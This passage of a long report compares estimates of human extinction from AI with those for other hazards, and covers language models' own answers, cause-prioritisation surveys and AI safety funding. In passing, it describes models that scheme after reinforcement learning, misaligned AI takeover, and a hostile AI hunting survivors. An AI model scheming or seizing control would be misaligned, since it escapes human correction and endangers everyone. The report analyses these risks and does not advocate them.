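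The personal comments below the statement show that people signed it for different reasons. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed to help establish common knowledge about a "possible need" for coordination. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order "to survive". The two might give very different probabilities of extinction, but both signed the statement. Its request was also modest. It asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

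### Whether policy should use these numbers

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that a percentage implies expertise that nobody has. Most people who hear "10%" from the head of alignment science at a leading company assume it is an expert estimate. According to Axios, people inside a company can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but almost nobody outside would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing.

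The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case against using such figures in policy. They start from the principle that a government which restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable sceptics could accept. They then consider three possible grounds for a probability:

- Past cases, as in insurance. There are no past cases of extinction by AI, and no similar events that everyone would accept as a substitute.
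- A theory that lets one calculate the risk, as astronomers can for an asteroid. No such theory exists for AI.
- A forecaster's judgement. This deserves trust when the forecaster has a good record on comparable questions, and for extinction nobody has one.

In a passage Shendruk quotes, they conclude that forecasters have no "special knowledge, evidence, or models" that make their hunches better than anyone else's. Shendruk adds that combining such guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one.

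Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion is too strong if it means that all estimates are equally good. Carlsmith's premises contain claims that evidence can support or undermine. For example, it is much harder now than in 2021 to doubt that anyone will soon build AI systems able to plan and do research at a high level. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no existing method can show a sceptic that the risk is 10% and not 0.1%.

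The usual reply is that doing nothing also depends on a guess. Carlsmith writes that our actions will often express "bets" about the future even if we never make explicit forecasts. Suppose that a pause in AI development would delay new medicines and so cost 8 million lives, about 0.1% of humanity, but would reduce the risk of extinction by a tenth. Counting only people alive today, it saves more lives than it costs if

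*p* × 1/10 > 0.1%, or *p* > 1%

where *p* is the risk without the pause. A government that accepts these figures and refuses to pause is acting as if the risk were below 1%, whether or not it ever writes down a number.

This shows that governments can't avoid the question, but it doesn't make the available answers reliable. The 1% threshold lies between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3% from the 2022 tournament, so the policy would depend on which group governments trusted. A measure that was just as effective but cost a thousandth as much would be worthwhile at any risk above 0.001%, which nearly every published estimate exceeds. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies like this, which make sense across a wide range of risk estimates, while Irving wants a pause now. The two sides could probably agree on many cheap precautions, and the unreliability of the estimates matters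 most for the expensive ones.

### What language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 large language models from 33 developers the main extinction question from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, word for word. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers who answered the same question in 2023 gave a median answer of 5%, and their answers varied about five times as much.

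Kauk queried each model five times at every available reasoning setting and averaged the results. He also asked each model for a 90% interval and the most likely cause. Loss of control over AI was the cause given in 88% of answers, competition between developers in 10%, and malicious use in almost none, although many human specialists consider malicious use a serious route to disaster.

More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The typical figure rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive. Newer models' estimates were closer together but not higher. More reasoning barely changed the central figure, though at the maximum setting it raised the upper end of the interval by 2.7 percentage points.

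Kauk concludes that these results probably reflect an average of human writing, shaped by the models' later training. They should not be counted as 241 new expert opinions. Language models learn from human writing, and Kauk points out that the survey question and its published results may have been in the training data. The models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities in 18% of cases. Developers later train the models to give measured answers on contested subjects, which could also push them towards the same moderate number.

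The 10% figure matches some of the most widely repeated individual estimates, including Hinton's lower figure and Toby Ord's one in ten, but not the median or mean of the human survey. People may copy such numbers too. One participant in the 2022 tournament, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 22%, suspected that others had seen Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates in the background material and treated them as the most pessimistic position they could respectably take.

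The link with price is the most interesting result because simple copying doesn't obviously explain it. More capable models might draw on a better understanding of what AI can do. They might also recall more of the specialist literature, where estimates are higher than among researchers in general. Kauk suggests withholding published estimates from a model's training to see whether its answers change. A much cheaper test would be to repeat the previous section's experiment on answer formats with language models. Kauk asked every model for a probability between 0 and 1. If asking for odds after a list of rare events moved the median from 10% to one in several million, the narrow agreement between models would be very weak evidence about the risk.

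## How estimated extinction risk from AI compares with asteroids, climate change, pandemics and nuclear war

Three sets of estimates compare AI with other threats to humanity, and AI ranks first or joint first in each. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the best guesses of people at a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford. Toby Ord published his estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) and discussed them in an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The third set comes from the XPT, the 2022 forecasting tournament. Hadshar lists the superforecasters' medians for each hazard. The experts' forecasts are covered in Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* for pathogens and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*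 for nuclear weapons.

| | Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Ord, 2020 | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | XPT experts on each hazard, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Fewer than 5,000 survivors | Fewer than 5,000 survivors |
| Deadline | 2100 | 2120 | 2100 | 2100 |
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pandemic | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pandemic | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
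| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Climate change | – | 0.1% | – | – |
| Asteroids and comets | – | 0.0001% | – | – |
| All natural hazards except disease | – | 0.01% | 0.0043% | – |
| Any cause | 19% | 16.7% | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

Ord's figure for AI is so high partly because he uses a broader outcome, which can include a future in which AI takes control and nobody dies, while the XPT counted only deaths. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* adds that Ord never says exactly what he means by "unaligned AI", so his 10% may or may not include deliberate misuse or a gradual shift to a world run by machines.

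The 2008 survey was informal. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They did not ask about climate change or asteroids, though several respondents wrote them in. AI and weapons based on molecular nanotechnology (machinery built atom by atom) tied for first place at 5% each. Twelve years later, Ord put nanotechnology in a mixed category with dystopias, aliens and radical scientific experiments, and gave the whole category 2%. A hazard can evidently move a long way in these lists without a disaster or near miss to explain the change.

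The XPT's pathogen figures are its weakest. Its funders worried that debate would spread dangerous ideas, so the organisers asked about these risks only in surveys before and after the tournament, and just seven biorisk experts completed the second one. Their answers also seem inconsistent. Their median forecast was that no bioweapon attack would kill more than 100,000 people by 2050, yet they put extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 at 1%. Williams suggests that they may not have connected the two questions, or may have had other routes to extinction in mind, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If they did include that route, some of the 1% is also risk from AI.

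### Counted risks and judged risks

Astronomers can count asteroids, which helps them estimate the risk they pose. If an impact large enough to threaten humanity's survival happens about once every 100 million years, the chance in an average century is about one in a million.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that astronomers know of four near-Earth asteroids more than 10 kilometres across, about the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, and think they have found them all. None of the four is on course to hit Earth in the next hundred years, which cuts the chance of such an impact this century from the average of about 1 in 1.5 million to roughly a hundredth of that. Comets of that size are about as likely as asteroids to hit Earth in an average century, and they are faster and harder to spot.

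Even for asteroids, estimating the risk of extinction takes judgement, because nobody knows whether people would survive the impact of one 10 kilometres across. Existing ideas for deflecting asteroids would not help against one that size, since it has about a thousand times the mass of an asteroid 1 kilometre across.

Humanity's survival so far also limits the total risk from nature, including hazards that nobody has discovered. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk were *r* per century, the chance of surviving that long would be

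(1 − *r*)^2000

If the natural risk of extinction were 1% per century, humanity's chance of surviving the roughly 2,000 centuries it has existed would be about 1 in 500 million. If the risk were 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be 37%, so our survival would be unremarkable. Ord concludes that the natural risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century. The typical lifespan of a mammal species points to a risk of about 1 in 10,000 per century, which is also Ord's estimate for natural hazards. This helps answer the objection that any species able to make the first calculation must have survived, however lucky it was.

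Natural pandemics also have a long record, but estimating extinction risk from it takes more extrapolation, because no recorded epidemic has come close to leaving only 5,000 people alive. Several XPT teams calculated from past epidemics a 20% to 24% chance that a pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. Forecasters then lowered this to account for modern medicine, to medians of 3.6% among superforecasters and 8.1% among biorisk experts. Both estimates are reasonable readings of the same history. *The extinction tournament* reports that the two groups generally agreed where there was clear past data, as with the extent of global warming, and disagreed about events that had never happened.

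Forecasters disagreed about which past events to count when estimating the risk of nuclear war. Most counted no past nuclear catastrophes, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki did not kill a tenth of humanity. Others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years, and some tried to estimate how close each Cold War near miss had come to war. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more. Forecasters also disagreed about nuclear winter, the theory that soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The models of this effect remain untested, and some forecasters suspected that arms control campaigners had built them to alarm people.

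AI has no comparable record. Ord gets his 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that we then lose control of our future. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction. But that trend would describe today's systems, and the worry is about later ones.

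According to *Summary of The Precipice (1 of 4)*, Ord starts with an initial impression of each risk and adjusts it based on the scientific evidence. The evidence on asteroids is strong enough that his initial impression hardly matters, but his estimate for AI still depends heavily on it, so another careful person with a different first impression could reach a very different estimate. Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*, considers climate change, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens big issues, but lists rogue AI and large asteroids among the lesser concerns.

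Ord published numerical estimates because a word like "serious" could mean one in a million or one in ten, and he thought it almost irresponsible not to say which he meant. He does not claim that his reasoning compels anyone to accept his numbers.

### How firm the order is

Dividing each group's figure for AI by its figure for another hazard shows how large an error it would take to change the order:

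| AI compared with | Sandberg and Bostrom | Ord | XPT superforecasters | XPT experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 2.5 times | 3 times | 38 times | 3 times |
| Nuclear war | 5 times | 100 times | 5 times | 5.5 times |
| Climate change | – | 100 times | – | – |
| Natural pandemic | 100 times | 1,000 times | 211 times | 300 times |
| Asteroids and comets | – | 100,000 times | – | – |

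If Ord overestimated the risk from AI a hundredfold and his other estimates were right, the risk from AI would be one in a thousand. That is still ten times his figure for all natural hazards except disease and a thousand times his figure for asteroids and comets. But it only equals his figures for nuclear war and climate change, and is far below his figure for engineered pandemics.

AI's lead over engineered pandemics is much less certain. Ord says each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, and a threefold error in one of them would make the two risks equal. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* finds even that margin of error surprisingly narrow for such a subject. The superforecasters are the exception, rating the risk from AI 38 times higher, but their figure for engineered pathogens fell about tenfold between the first survey and the last.

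An estimate for AI more than a hundred times lower than Ord's can reverse most of his ranking. Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor of 0.0005%, or 1 in 200,000, for AI by 2120. On Ord's figures for the other risks, that would put AI below nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics, though still five times above asteroids and comets. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that the order did change among the XPT's most optimistic participants, whose lowest estimates for nuclear war, excluding zeros, were higher than their lowest for AI. People who are confident that AI is safe can give it almost any tiny probability, but that is harder to do for nuclear war because thousands of warheads already exist.

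The figures in the experts' column are also hard to compare because different people supplied each one, and specialists may overrate the hazard they study. The nuclear experts put nuclear extinction at 0.55%, while experts in other fields put it at 0.19%. People who worked on existential risk in general gave 0.7%, so specialisation can't be the only reason for higher estimates, but there were only 13 nuclear experts and 14 generalists. It would be better to compare one group's answers for every hazard, as the superforecasters' column does.

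Grilo (2022), in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*, combined Metaculus forecasts with some personal guesses. Grilo gave AI about the same relative importance as Ord did, but gave climate change and engineered pathogens only about a third of the importance Ord gave them. This is some support for ranking AI first, but weaker than a fully independent check would provide, since many Metaculus users have presumably read Ord.

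### Extinction and mass death

AI does not clearly come first when the question is about killing a large part of humanity instead of all of it:

| | 2008 conference: at least a billion dead | XPT superforecasters: over 10% dead in five years | XPT experts on each hazard: over 10% dead in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear war | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 0.8% | 3% |
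| Natural pandemic | 5% | 1% | 0.85% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the 2008 respondents thought it was twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people. Only the XPT experts still ranked AI first. The ranking also changes with severity in forecasts from an episode of The Nonlinear Library, a podcast of forum posts read aloud. In those forecasts, nuclear war and engineered pathogens were the most likely causes of a major catastrophe, but AI was at least six times as likely as nuclear war, the second most likely cause, to bring humanity close to extinction.

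People expect an AI catastrophe to be more likely than other catastrophes to kill everyone. Dividing the superforecasters' extinction figures by their catastrophe figures suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear catastrophes and 0.2% of natural pandemics. The 2008 median estimates for AI were 5% for a billion deaths and 5% for extinction, which suggests that people thought an AI able to kill a billion people would surely kill everyone.

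Nuclear war would probably spare many people in the Southern Hemisphere, on remote islands and in the Arctic. Natural diseases evolve to spread, and killing every host does not help them spread. A hostile AI system could keep looking for survivors. Ord makes a similar argument about engineered pandemics, since someone may design a pathogen to kill as many people as possible. This would explain why he puts the risk from them at more than 300 times the risk from natural ones. The superforecasters accepted this argument only in part. They thought an engineered pathogen slightly less likely than a natural one to kill a tenth of humanity, but about six times as likely to cause extinction.

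A reader who cares mainly about how many people die this century might expect nuclear war to come out ahead on the superforecasters' figures. It is actually close. If a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of humanity, the expected loss from AI is

(2.13% − 0.38%) × 10% + 0.38% × 100% = 0.56% of humanity

The same calculation for nuclear war gives 0.47%. If such catastrophes instead kill 20% of people on average, the figures are 0.73% for AI and 0.86% for nuclear war. The two figures are equal when the average death toll is about 14%. This treats the group's medians as one person's beliefs, which is only roughly fair, but it shows that a small chance of killing everyone can matter as much as a larger chance of killing a tenth of people.

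### Changes since Ord's table

In *The Precipice Revisited*, written about four years after his book came out, Ord reviewed four of the hazards and judged that nuclear risk had risen. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war, and New START, the main treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in early 2026 with no replacement in sight. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace, had also withdrawn from the field. Ord had based his original estimate of one in a thousand partly on the lack of a known scientific pathway from a war with current arsenals to human extinction. He expected those arsenals to grow, perhaps by a lot.

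Ord saw some changes that lowered the risk from pandemics and others that raised it. Scientists developed several COVID-19 vaccines within a year, while the fastest previous vaccine had taken ten. Cheap genetic sequencing and cleaner indoor air could stop future outbreaks earlier, whether natural or engineered. But governments spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, risky laboratory research continued, and Ord thought language models would help more people learn to make dangerous pathogens.

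Ord had built his main scenario around systems like the leading ones of 2020, which were game-playing agents that pursued victory against an opponent. The language models that came later were not agents by default and had absorbed a huge amount of human writing about right and wrong, so he thought his old scenario no longer applied directly. More worryingly, the largest companies in the world had begun to race each other. By November 2025, language models had also become less reassuring. The summary of *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), an interview with Ord, describes models that now seek goals and sometimes scheme as a result of reinforcement learning (training by reward).

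Open Nuclear Network (2024) and the Forecasting Research Institute have since surveyed experts on nuclear risk alone. Pax Sapiens' *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* reports that the experts gave a 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045, half the public's estimate and well above the superforecasters'. If one happened, they thought a conflict between Russia and NATO was the most likely cause, at 26%. The survey updates only the nuclear estimate in this comparison, so it can't show whether AI still ranks above nuclear war.

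### The case that climate change is underrated

The table's only figure for extinction from climate change is one philosopher's estimate, because neither the 2008 survey nor the XPT included a question about it. Luke Kemp and other climate researchers argue that scientists have studied extreme warming too little, and that lists of separate hazards miss the indirect harm from climate change. A hotter world could have more famine, migration and conflict, any of which could make a war or a pandemic more likely. A list like Ord's would count the resulting deaths under "nuclear war" or "pandemic".

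Ord's own work partly supports both points. He began the book expecting to show fairly easily that climate change could not be much of an existential risk, and found this harder than he had thought. One published study finds that carbon dioxide alone cannot set off a runaway greenhouse effect that boils away the oceans. Scientists are less sure about a milder version, which might add around 40°C. Leading models suggest that burning all accessible fossil fuel would cause 9°C to 13°C of warming by 2300.

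Ord accepts that indirect effects can be larger than direct ones. He thinks the possibility of war between great powers adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the century, over ten times his estimate of the direct risk from nuclear war. If climate change increased that contribution by a tenth, it would add another 0.1 percentage points through war, the same as his estimate of the direct risk from climate change.

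That would double climate change's figure to 0.2%, a fiftieth of his figure for AI. Climate change would have to make the danger from great-power war about ten times larger to match AI through war alone. The list also doesn't show AI's indirect effects, such as the risk that AI destabilises nuclear deterrence or helps someone design a virus. Counting every indirect effect would raise the figures for both AI and climate change, and nobody has shown which would rise more.

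Ord's other reply is that the worst cases have become less likely. Emissions are heading for the lower half of the range that climate scientists use, far from the path behind the most alarming forecasts. Estimates of how strongly the climate responds have also narrowed. When he wrote the book, the estimated chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C was about 1 in 6. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has since put the chance of more than 5°C at about 5%. But in the forum discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, a commenter who appears to be Ord mentions the long run of record heat and says that "mixed" may be a better summary of the news on climate.

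These replies address how much warming to expect, the better-studied part of the problem. Kemp's complaint is partly about what societies would do under extreme warming, and better climate models wouldn't help predict that. Ord's estimate of one in a thousand for climate change could be several times too low without contradicting any of the evidence he cites. It would have to be a hundred times too low to match his estimate for AI, unless the AI estimate is also too high.

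### Whether the estimates are inflated

David Thorstad, a philosopher who has written at length about existential risk, argues that several of the published figures are inflated. A simple statistical effect gives one reason to suspect it of whichever hazard ranks highest. Suppose that five hazards each have a true risk of 1 in 1,000, and that each estimate is equally likely to be ten times too high, correct, or ten times too low. The chance that at least one of the five is ten times too high is

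1 − (2/3)^5 = 87%

So when a researcher ranks the five hazards, the top one will usually appear to carry a 1% risk, although all five are equally dangerous. The less anyone knows about a hazard, the larger the possible errors in its estimate, and the more likely it is to be ranked first by mistake. This mistake is much more likely with AI than with asteroids.

Superforecasters rejected the high estimates of extinction risk from AI but still ranked it first among the causes of extinction. This is the best evidence that AI's lead isn't just one person's random error, because such a lead should not persist when other people make the estimates. It is weaker evidence against shared errors, since the participants read many of the same arguments and some of the same numbers. It also doesn't show that the estimates are the right size. AI could be the largest extinction risk even if that risk is ten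 or a hundred times smaller than Ord thinks.

Thorstad has a separate argument, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, that high estimates undermine a common reason for acting on them. People who give high figures often add that preventing extinction has astronomical value, because so many future generations depend on it. But if the danger stays high, those generations will probably never exist. Suppose the risk is *r* in every century and each century of human life has value *v*. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of surviving it by *fr*. Counting the rest of this century, the future that survival makes possible is worth *v*/*r* on average, so the gain is

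*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

If every century is equally valuable, removing all of this century's extinction risk is worth only one century of human life, whether the risk is 1 in 6 or 1 in 600. If each century is better than the last by the same amount, the gain is *fv*/*r*, where *f* is the fraction of this century's risk removed, *v* is the value of this century and *r* is the risk per century. A person who thinks the risk is a hundred times higher should then value the work a hundred times less.

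Ord would reject the assumption that the risk stays constant. He describes the present as a dangerous period that can last only a handful of centuries, because humanity will either destroy itself or learn to control the risks. If it learns, it could have a very long future. Thorstad replies that anyone who relies on this must show that the risk will fall very far and stay low, which is a much stronger claim than saying the risk is high now.

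One reader of Thorstad's paper thought it overstated how hard it is to reduce long-term risk. Thorstad treats a later risk of 1 in 10,000 per century as small, but at that rate humanity would have practically no chance of lasting ten billion years. The reader found it absurd to suppose that the risk could never fall further, since people routinely make failures much less likely once they put in the effort. That is a fair point about engineering, where people can test a design and learn from its failures, but it is less convincing for risks that allow no second attempt.

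## How the community ranks AI safety as a priority and where its money goes

The existential-risk community judges a problem by its scale, how neglected it is, and its tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. It looks beyond scale because extra money may do little about a likely hazard, or others may already spend so much on it that one more dollar hardly matters. People who think AI is the most likely cause of extinction therefore still have to decide whether AI safety is the best use of the next dollar.

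### Scale, neglectedness and tractability

Holden Karnofsky developed this test around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, a project that later became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt turned it into a formula with three ratios:

- Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem that people solve.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that comes from one extra dollar.

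Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. In this invented example, the less likely hazard deserves the money:

| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction this century | 3% | 0.3% |
| Current spending per year | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Scale: risk removed by solving 1% of the problem | 0.03 points | 0.003 points |
| Tractability: share solved per 1% more money | 0.1% | 0.1% |
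| Neglectedness: increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Risk removed by an extra $1 million | 0.0003 points | 0.003 points |

Hazard A is ten times as likely as hazard B to kill everyone, but an extra $1 million removes ten times as much risk when spent on B. If tractability stays the same, B remains the better use of extra money until its budget reaches $100 million, a tenth of A's.

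The result depends heavily on how quickly returns diminish. The formula with constant tractability implies that a problem with a hundred times less money gets a hundred times more progress from the next dollar. *Against neglectedness* objects to treating neglectedness as a separate factor, and proposes estimating the rate of diminishing returns from a project's own history. If progress grows in proportion to *R* to the power *D*, where *R* is the resources spent so far, the next unit adds

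(*R* + 1)^*D* − *R*^*D*

With *D* = 0.5, the next dollar makes only about ten times more progress on a problem with a hundredth of the funding. That cancels hazard A's tenfold greater risk, so the two hazards tie. People who apply the test to extinction have to guess *D*, because nobody can observe what percentage of the AI problem past spending has solved. Malaria researchers, by contrast, can look up how many deaths each earlier programme prevented.

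According to EA Concepts, a reference site on effective altruism, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours rated AI risk in 2016 as over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, its lowest-rated area.

### What effective altruists say

Since 2015 a series of surveys has asked effective altruists how much priority each cause should get. Rethink Priorities, which runs the surveys, has recorded a large change in what comes first:

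| Wave | Answers | Highest-rated causes |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | Global poverty, well ahead |
| 2019 | 1,687 | Global poverty, then climate change, then AI (single top cause) |
| 2022 | About 3,000 | Global poverty and AI, closely followed by biosecurity |
| 2024 | About 1,850 | AI and global poverty, then biosecurity and animal welfare |

In 2019, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

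In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan summarises the 2024 results. About 70% of respondents rated AI a top or near-top priority, about the same share as for global poverty. Slightly more called AI the highest priority (35%) than global poverty (30%). Biosecurity was a top or near-top priority for 62%, but only 15% gave it the highest rating. Respondents were divided on climate change, with 35% rating it top or near-top and 38% wanting it to get only some resources or none.

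AI and animal welfare are the only causes whose ratings have risen steadily. Ballan lists nuclear security and climate change among the causes whose ratings fell to their lowest level in 2024, after a broad peak around 2020. However, the report on the 2022 wave described a sharp rise for nuclear security and biosecurity between 2020 and 2022, and gave the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as possible causes. It is therefore unclear when nuclear security peaked, though its rating had evidently fallen by 2024.

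Part of the trend may come from changes in who answers. The 2024 sample was about 40% smaller than the 2022 sample, and if the people who dropped out cared less about AI, AI's average rating would rise without anyone changing their mind.

Engagement with the movement predicts priorities better than age, sex or student status. Moss and Schmiess found in 2020 that support for causes concerned with the long-term future rose with people's self-reported engagement. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a long-term cause, and 13% only to one that helps people now. Among the less engaged, the shares were 26% and 31%. When respondents divided the movement's resources in 2024, the highly engaged gave 38.9% to long-term causes and 29.6% to those that help people now, while the less engaged gave 29.7% and 45.8%.

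The measure of engagement may favour AI. One reader of the 2022 results pointed out that people count as engaged mainly if they work directly for the movement's organisations, so a committed aid worker at an ordinary charity may count as less engaged. The same reader said that organisers had rarely invited advocates of global health to the movement's Leaders Forum, which matters when comparing leaders' priorities with members'. In a supplementary survey of about 600 members in the winter of 2023–24, respondents on average wanted 29.7% of resources to go to global health, 23.2% to AI and 16% to other existential risks. Leaders at the 2019 forum had wanted more for AI and less for global health.

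Many members think AI could be dangerous within ten years, so they could prioritize AI safety for the sake of people alive today. But those who give it high priority also tend to care about the distant future. In 2024, they gave long-term causes almost twice the share of resources that other respondents did.

### What safety leaders want more of

The safety leaders in the February 2026 Summit survey also rated how resources for each area should change, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Human takeover aided by AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources to address it. Work on making the long-term future better, beyond mere survival, scored +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover, in which systems with unintended goals seize control, scored −0.14.

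Misaligned AI, the risk that most people associate with AI safety, was the one these leaders, on average, wanted slightly less spent on. But respondents who expected AGI by 2032 or earlier leaned towards more work on misaligned AI, while those who expected AGI later leaned substantially towards less.

Respondents could also choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. They most often chose advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% of the 58 people who answered chose technical AI safety research, ranking it tenth of 14. Funding for technical research had just increased sharply, and attendees who wrote memos for the meeting broadly agreed that the field was short of talent, not funding. Someone who considers technical research essential could easily leave it out for those reasons. One respondent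 wanted a slowdown or pause in AI development to be a separate category, and would have given it "much more".

A commenter on the results thought the question about risks was too confusing to conclude much from the answers. The organisers had asked what the community should do "on the current margin". The commenter guessed that some respondents imagined a growing budget and wanted more for almost everything, while others imagined a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another.

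The same person can give opposite answers under the two readings. Suppose a respondent thinks misaligned AI gets 70% of the community's resources but should get 60%, and that the total should double. She would answer "less" if she assumed a fixed budget, because the share should fall, but "more" if she assumed a growing one, because 60% of the doubled budget is 120% of the current total, up from 70%. The average of −0.14 is close enough to zero that this confusion could have determined whether it was negative or positive. The result for human takeover is more reliable, because nearly three quarters of respondents wanted more work on it.

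### Where the grants go

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these sums:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $168 million | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million so far |

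AI received between five and six times as much funding as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. Funding for both has grown very fast, so the increase for AI has not come from cuts to biosecurity.

In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* warned that its AI grants might not increase dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes more staff time per dollar than expanding old ones. But in August alone, the funder committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute, 12 days after the first conversation.

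Coefficient Giving gave over $1 billion in 2025, about a third of it to AI safety and about 6% to biosecurity. It also funds global health, and describes a $276 million grant for malaria nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, funded jointly with GiveWell, as its largest ever. According to GiveWell, Coefficient Giving has also set aside $175 million in 2026 for other global health work that GiveWell recommends.

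Coefficient Giving's letter describes roughly the aim of spending money so that the next dollar would do equal good in every cause. A funder that strictly followed a single ranking would move money from malaria to AI until this was true of both, but Coefficient Giving says it equalises returns within causes and only "sometimes" across them. It keeps separate budgets for different worldviews, partly because comparing a child saved from malaria with a small cut in extinction risk requires contested judgements about future generations. Its chief executive also wants it to focus less on the marginal dollar. Some of its best grants went to organisations that did not exist until its staff recruited a founder, so a comparison of existing opportunities would have missed them.

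Other funders are smaller but growing. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025 and may direct about $350 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, may give about $250 million, though its programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. The rough total, including smaller funders, rises from $550 million in 2025 to $1.8 billion in 2026. These totals count some money twice because it passes through two funders, and they exclude AI companies' own spending on safety.

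### Comparison with public spending

80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts worldwide climate finance at about $1.6 trillion a year, spending to prevent the worst pandemics at under $10 billion, and spending on AI alignment and control at $1 billion. Elsewhere, 80,000 Hours puts spending to prevent engineered pandemics at only $1–2 billion, presumably because that figure covers fewer activities.

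Dividing Toby Ord's risk estimates by these sums gives a crude version of the test, which assumes that all the problems are equally tractable:

| | Ord's estimate | Spending per year | Risk per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | $1–1.8 billion | 5.6–10 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | $1–10 billion | 0.33–3.3 points |
| Climate change | 0.1% | $1,600 billion | 0.00006 points |

Most climate finance pays for things like power stations that people would want anyway, but AI is still several hundred times ahead of climate change if we count only the $6–10 billion that philanthropists give.

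AI safety's lead over engineered pandemics could be anywhere from less than 2 times to 30 times. The low end uses the higher figure for AI safety spending and the lower one for pandemic spending. At that end, Ord's threefold margin of error means a dollar for biosecurity could do more good than a dollar for AI safety. Pandemic work may also be more tractable. 80,000 Hours calls it unusually solvable because wastewater monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment and ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air would help against almost any pathogen.

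Asteroids do far worse on this test. With Ord's estimate of 0.0001% for asteroid risk and AI spending of $1.8 billion, the next dollar should go to asteroids only if the world spent less than about $18,000 a year on them. Using the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI risk instead of Ord's figure raises that threshold to about $470,000. Governments already spend far more than either amount on finding asteroids. Asteroid detection is unusually tractable, since telescopes demonstrably find the objects, but that would have to outweigh a huge difference in risk per dollar. Because of past detections, there are also fewer asteroids left to find with additional spending.

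Nuclear war is a closer case. On Ord's figures, the next dollar should go to reducing nuclear risk if spending on it were below about $18 million a year. On the superforecasters' figures, that threshold is about $350 million. Two people who both rank AI as the greater risk could therefore disagree about whether to fund work on AI or on nuclear war.

### Career advice

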